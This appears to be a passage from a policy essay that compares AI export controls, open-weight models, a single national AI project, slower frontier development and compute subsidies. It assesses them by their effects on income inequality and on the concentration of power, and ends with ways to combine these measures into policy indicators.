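An international project could reverse the effect on power if no member controlled it. Suppose three members have 55%, 25% and 20% of the votes. Under simple majority rule, the largest member decides everything. If decisions require two-thirds of the votes, that member still has a veto but needs the support of one of the others, and the three members' shares of voting power on the Banzhaf index are 60%, 20% and 20%.

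Voting rules matter only while members obey them, and a government that hosted all the data centres could seize them during a crisis, so members would need to spread the hardware over several countries. Such a project has no close precedent. Power is the only measure for which the direction of the effect follows almost automatically from the merger.

### Slower frontier development

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it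 has not become law.

A general slowdown would help workers whose jobs AI would otherwise take sooner, and it would give governments time to prepare. It would hurt investors in AI and people who need what faster progress might bring, such as new medicines. Income inequality would probably be lower on all three measures than with faster development, but lower inequality between countries could still leave poor people worse off. If a slowdown halved every country's gains in the high case of the IMF's model, the ratio of American to low-income countries' incomes would rise by 1.3% instead of 2.6%, but a person earning $2,000 a year in a low-income country would have $27 a year less than without the slowdown, a small case of levelling down.

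The effect on power depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. If only the leader pauses for six weeks, its lead shrinks to about four and a half months. If both pause, the lead stays at six months. If a government bans anyone from exceeding the leader's current capabilities, the rival catches up within six months, but if it gives licences only to companies already at the frontier, the rival may never catch up.

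Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), in *Minding the AI Power Gap*, make this objection to licensing and also warn that a pause could widen power gaps between countries. They are right about a pause that rich countries design around their own companies. Their warning is weaker against a limit that binds only the most advanced developers, because companies in poorer countries would be far below it. Neither side has much evidence, since no long industry-wide slowdown has yet occurred.

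### Subsidies for compute

The UN panel reports that major economies are investing in domestic data centres, often under the name of sovereign AI. India and the African Union's members are also subsidising compute.

When a government funds data centres, the companies that own them and the foreign firms that sell the chips gain first. Taxpayers pay, and local researchers and businesses gain if they receive cheap access. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on a data centre, of which $700 million buys imported chips. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth about $240 million after three years. The country gains only if people use the chips productively during those years, after which the government needs more money to replace them.

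Subsidies in poorer countries could lower between-country inequality slightly. But rich countries can afford much larger subsidies, so a worldwide subsidy race would probably raise it. Within a country, subsidies tend to move money from ordinary taxpayers to the owners of data centres. A government could reverse this by keeping an ownership stake for its citizens, a step toward universal basic capital. The effect on global individual inequality is unclear because subsidies could lower inequality between countries while raising it within them.

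Power becomes less concentrated among countries when more of them own compute, but the UN panel notes that the supply chain depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. A country that buys its own chips still depends on these companies for replacements. But it can keep using the chips for years if a supplier stops selling to it, whereas a country that rents compute can lose access the same day. Under the November rule, a government in one of the five listed countries may also need an American licence before its subsidy can buy anything.

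### The scores together

The following table assumes modest AI progress, a national rather than an international project, a slowdown that applies to all frontier developers, and subsidies in poorer countries.

| Policy | Between-country inequality | Within-country inequality | Global individual inequality | Power concentration | What could reverse a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Little change for controls on China; rises if they reach poorer countries | Unclear | Little change for controls on China; rises if they reach poorer countries | Rises | An autocracy would otherwise have taken a decisive lead |
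| Release of open-weight models | Falls slightly | Unclear | Falls slightly | Falls | Open models make very large attacks possible |
| Single national project | Rises | Unclear; falls if citizens share the profits | Probably rises | Rises sharply | Several countries share control and hardware |
| Slower frontier development | Falls slightly | Falls for a time | Falls slightly | Unclear | Governments license only existing leaders, which raises power concentration |
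| Compute subsidies | Falls slightly | Rises | Unclear | Falls among countries | Rich countries outspend poor ones, or citizens own the data centres |

The signs on power are more reliable than those on income for export controls and a single project, because both policies directly change who controls compute or models. For a slowdown, the signs on income are more reliable, because delaying AI's gains also delays their unequal distribution.

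### Modest or transformative AI

At the low end of the forecasts the UN panel reports, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity over ten years. In one full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops toward zero.

In a survey that the panel cites, the median economist expected American productivity to grow by 1.2% a year until 2030, or by 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. The faster growth would add about 4% to output after five years. The economists disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb a given level of AI, rather than how fast AI would advance. A policymaker who knew which kind of AI was coming would therefore still be uncertain about wages.

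If AI's effects stay modest, none of the five policies changes incomes much. In the IMF's model, halving poorer countries' access to AI reduces their output by only about one percentage point. Raising adoption through electricity, schooling and cheap phones would help them more than winning a dispute over chips. A single national project would be hard to justify because it would concentrate power sharply to manage a fairly ordinary technology.

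Transformative AI would make the location and ownership of compute much more important. In Growiec and colleagues' model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, including computers and robots. If each country's income were proportional to its present compute, Americans, about 4% of the world's people, would receive 75% of world income. The between-country part of the MLD would be at least 1.5, compared with about 0.39 in 2018. This calculation is extreme because countries also own land, factories and other capital, and some of the compute in one country belongs to people in another. But it shows why a policy that barely affects incomes today could matter more than any other after full automation.

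Export controls would then sharply raise income inequality for every country they excluded, including China. Compute subsidies in poorer countries would become more valuable, provided citizens owned the hardware. Open-weight models would reduce income inequality less than they do now, because software would be plentiful and the profits would go to the owners of the machines that ran it. A slowdown would delay the fall in labour's share and leave more time to spread ownership. A single project might be able to make itself impossible to remove.

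Growiec and colleagues suggest that manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, so manual workers might gain on office workers for a while. Poorer countries have more manual workers, so the gap between countries could narrow before widening.

### Policies that help on several measures

Policies that spread both AI's benefits and control over it, such as adapting AI to neglected languages, can improve several measures at once. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion in AI systems. In one case, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Better models would help patients there, who are among the world's poorest people. If local institutions controlled the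 data and could run the models themselves, power would also become less concentrated.

AI services work best where other services already exist. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinal damage, which can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because an existing care network treated the people whose scans showed a problem.

Countries that buy together can also bargain for better terms. Gruver-Barr and LaForge suggest modelling this on Gavi, a partnership that has helped immunise nearly 900 million children in developing countries. An AI equivalent could buy compute, fund local data and negotiate contracts for many small states. It would lower between-country and global individual inequality and, as long as it bought from several suppliers, reduce any single supplier's leverage.

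Payments to citizens can reduce income inequality while making citizens more dependent on whoever pays them. Suppose a company that controls the leading AI pays every person in a poor country $2,000 a year, doubling average income from $2,000 to $4,000. Between-country inequality falls, and the country's own Gini halves because everyone receives the same sum. But half the country's income now depends on one company's decision, and its government might hesitate to regulate that company or tax its profits. If citizens instead received the same total in equal parts from shares they owned in 20 independent companies, losing the income from one company would cost each person only $100 a year.

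A useful check on any redistribution policy is the largest share of people's income that one actor could cut off. Cash from a government with free elections scores better on this check than cash from a ruler nobody can remove, even though the two payments would count the same in income statistics.

Wiaterek and Snoeij think sharing AI's benefits could affect the global order more than foreign aid does, because medium-sized countries can offer less AI than aid, so recipients would have fewer alternatives to the United States and China. The UN panel lists discounted access to private models among the ways to support local developers, but a company can withdraw that access, which it can't do with a model that developers have downloaded. The same concern applies to the windfall clause and to any global dividend unless an independent trust holds the money.

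Protecting a national AI champion from competition has a similar drawback. It may narrow the gap with richer countries, but it gives one firm more power at home over prices, data and politicians. Capital taxes carry less of this risk because the revenue goes to a government that voters may be able to replace.

### What official bodies measure

Official bodies track some of these effects but rarely compare them. The UN panel's July 2026 report gives countries' shares of compute and of notable models, the market shares of leading suppliers, the number of people who use AI, and the availability of AI in each country's main language. The panel defines the AI divide as more than a gap in access, because countries that rely on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. This definition brings the report closer to measuring power than most economic reports.

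The panel calls income distribution "the unresolved core question". It expects that AI may narrow skill gaps within particular tasks while widening gaps between firms, regions and countries, and between capital and labour. It recommends updating national statistics and giving statisticians more data from AI developers, so governments can track wages, jobs and distribution.

The UN General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, which limits what it can contribute on power because it cannot assess AI weapons. The panel is also supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so it does not say which measure should come first. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027.

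The World Bank's report on AI focuses on how exposure, adoption and growth differ between developing and rich countries, which suits a concern with inequality between countries. It also discusses who loses work within countries, but gives much less attention to AI companies' power over governments.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, addresses safety rather than inequality. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Testing could help outsiders check powerful companies, but the signatories could keep every promise while AI's profits and compute became more concentrated.

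BIS's binding threshold measures how much computing power a data centre provides to companies from particular countries, so it is a measure of power. But its purpose is to limit the power of America's rivals, and the rule places no equivalent limit on American companies.

### Ways to combine the measures

A single weighted index would give every policy one score:

S = w₁ΔB + w₂ΔW + w₃ΔG + w₄ΔP

where ΔB, ΔW, ΔG and ΔP are the changes in between-country inequality, within-country inequality, global individual inequality and power concentration, and the weights add up to 1. A lower score is better. The formula counts some changes twice, because the global MLD is the sum of its between-country and within-country parts. Equal weights of 0.25 really give 0.5 to each of those parts and only 0.25 to power.

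Even with the duplicates left out, a government still faces the harder problem of choosing a weight for power. Suppose a single project with a generous dividend lowers the global MLD by 0.10 and raises the Herfindahl index by 0.30, while shared regional data centres lower the MLD by 0.02 and leave the Herfindahl index unchanged. With a weight of 0.20 on power and 0.80 on incomes, the project scores −0.020 and the data centres −0.016, so the project ranks first. With a weight of 0.25 on power, the project scores 0 and the data centres −0.015, so the data centres rank first. A government could not determine the right weight from evidence. The formula also implies that a large enough dividend can make up for any loss of power, including one that citizens could never reverse.

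Publishing a set of separate indicators avoids the need for these weights. Officials would report the between-country and within-country parts of the mean log deviation (MLD), shares of compute and votes, and the share of people's income that one actor could cut off. This would show where the indicators conflict, and outsiders could check the figures. But the set gives no rule for choosing a policy when the indicators disagree, and politicians could quote whichever one favoured their policy, as both sides did in the debate over globalisation. Governments could reduce this problem by announcing the deciding indicator before they choose a policy.

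A third method sets a limit on power concentration and compares incomes only among the policies that stay within it. In the example, a limit of 0.10 on any increase in the Herfindahl index would rule out the single project, whatever dividend it offered. A government would then choose the remaining policy with the highest Atkinson equivalent income, yₑ. The argument from reversibility supports limiting power concentration before comparing incomes.

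The limit has weaknesses too. It would allow a policy that raised the index by 0.099 but reject one that raised it by 0.101, even if the second saved many more lives. The result also depends on how officials define the market, so the five leading developers can look either highly concentrated or almost insignificant. It would be better to write the limit as conditions that a court or auditor could check. For example, no supplier should be able to shut down an essential service without notice, every contract should have an end date, and any project with the most capable models should need the consent of more than one independent institution.

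Such conditions would prevent lasting control without blocking every temporary advantage. Auditors would still need published indicators to tell whether a supplier has become irreplaceable.

Any limit also has to deal with the concentration that already exists. The country index for compute is more than three times the American merger threshold of 0.18, so every realistic policy would exceed a limit set at that level. A limit only on increases would let the current concentration continue indefinitely. A workable rule would forbid large increases now and set a date by which the existing level has to fall. Governments that depend on American or Chinese suppliers have the strongest reason to demand that date, but they are also the least able to enforce it.
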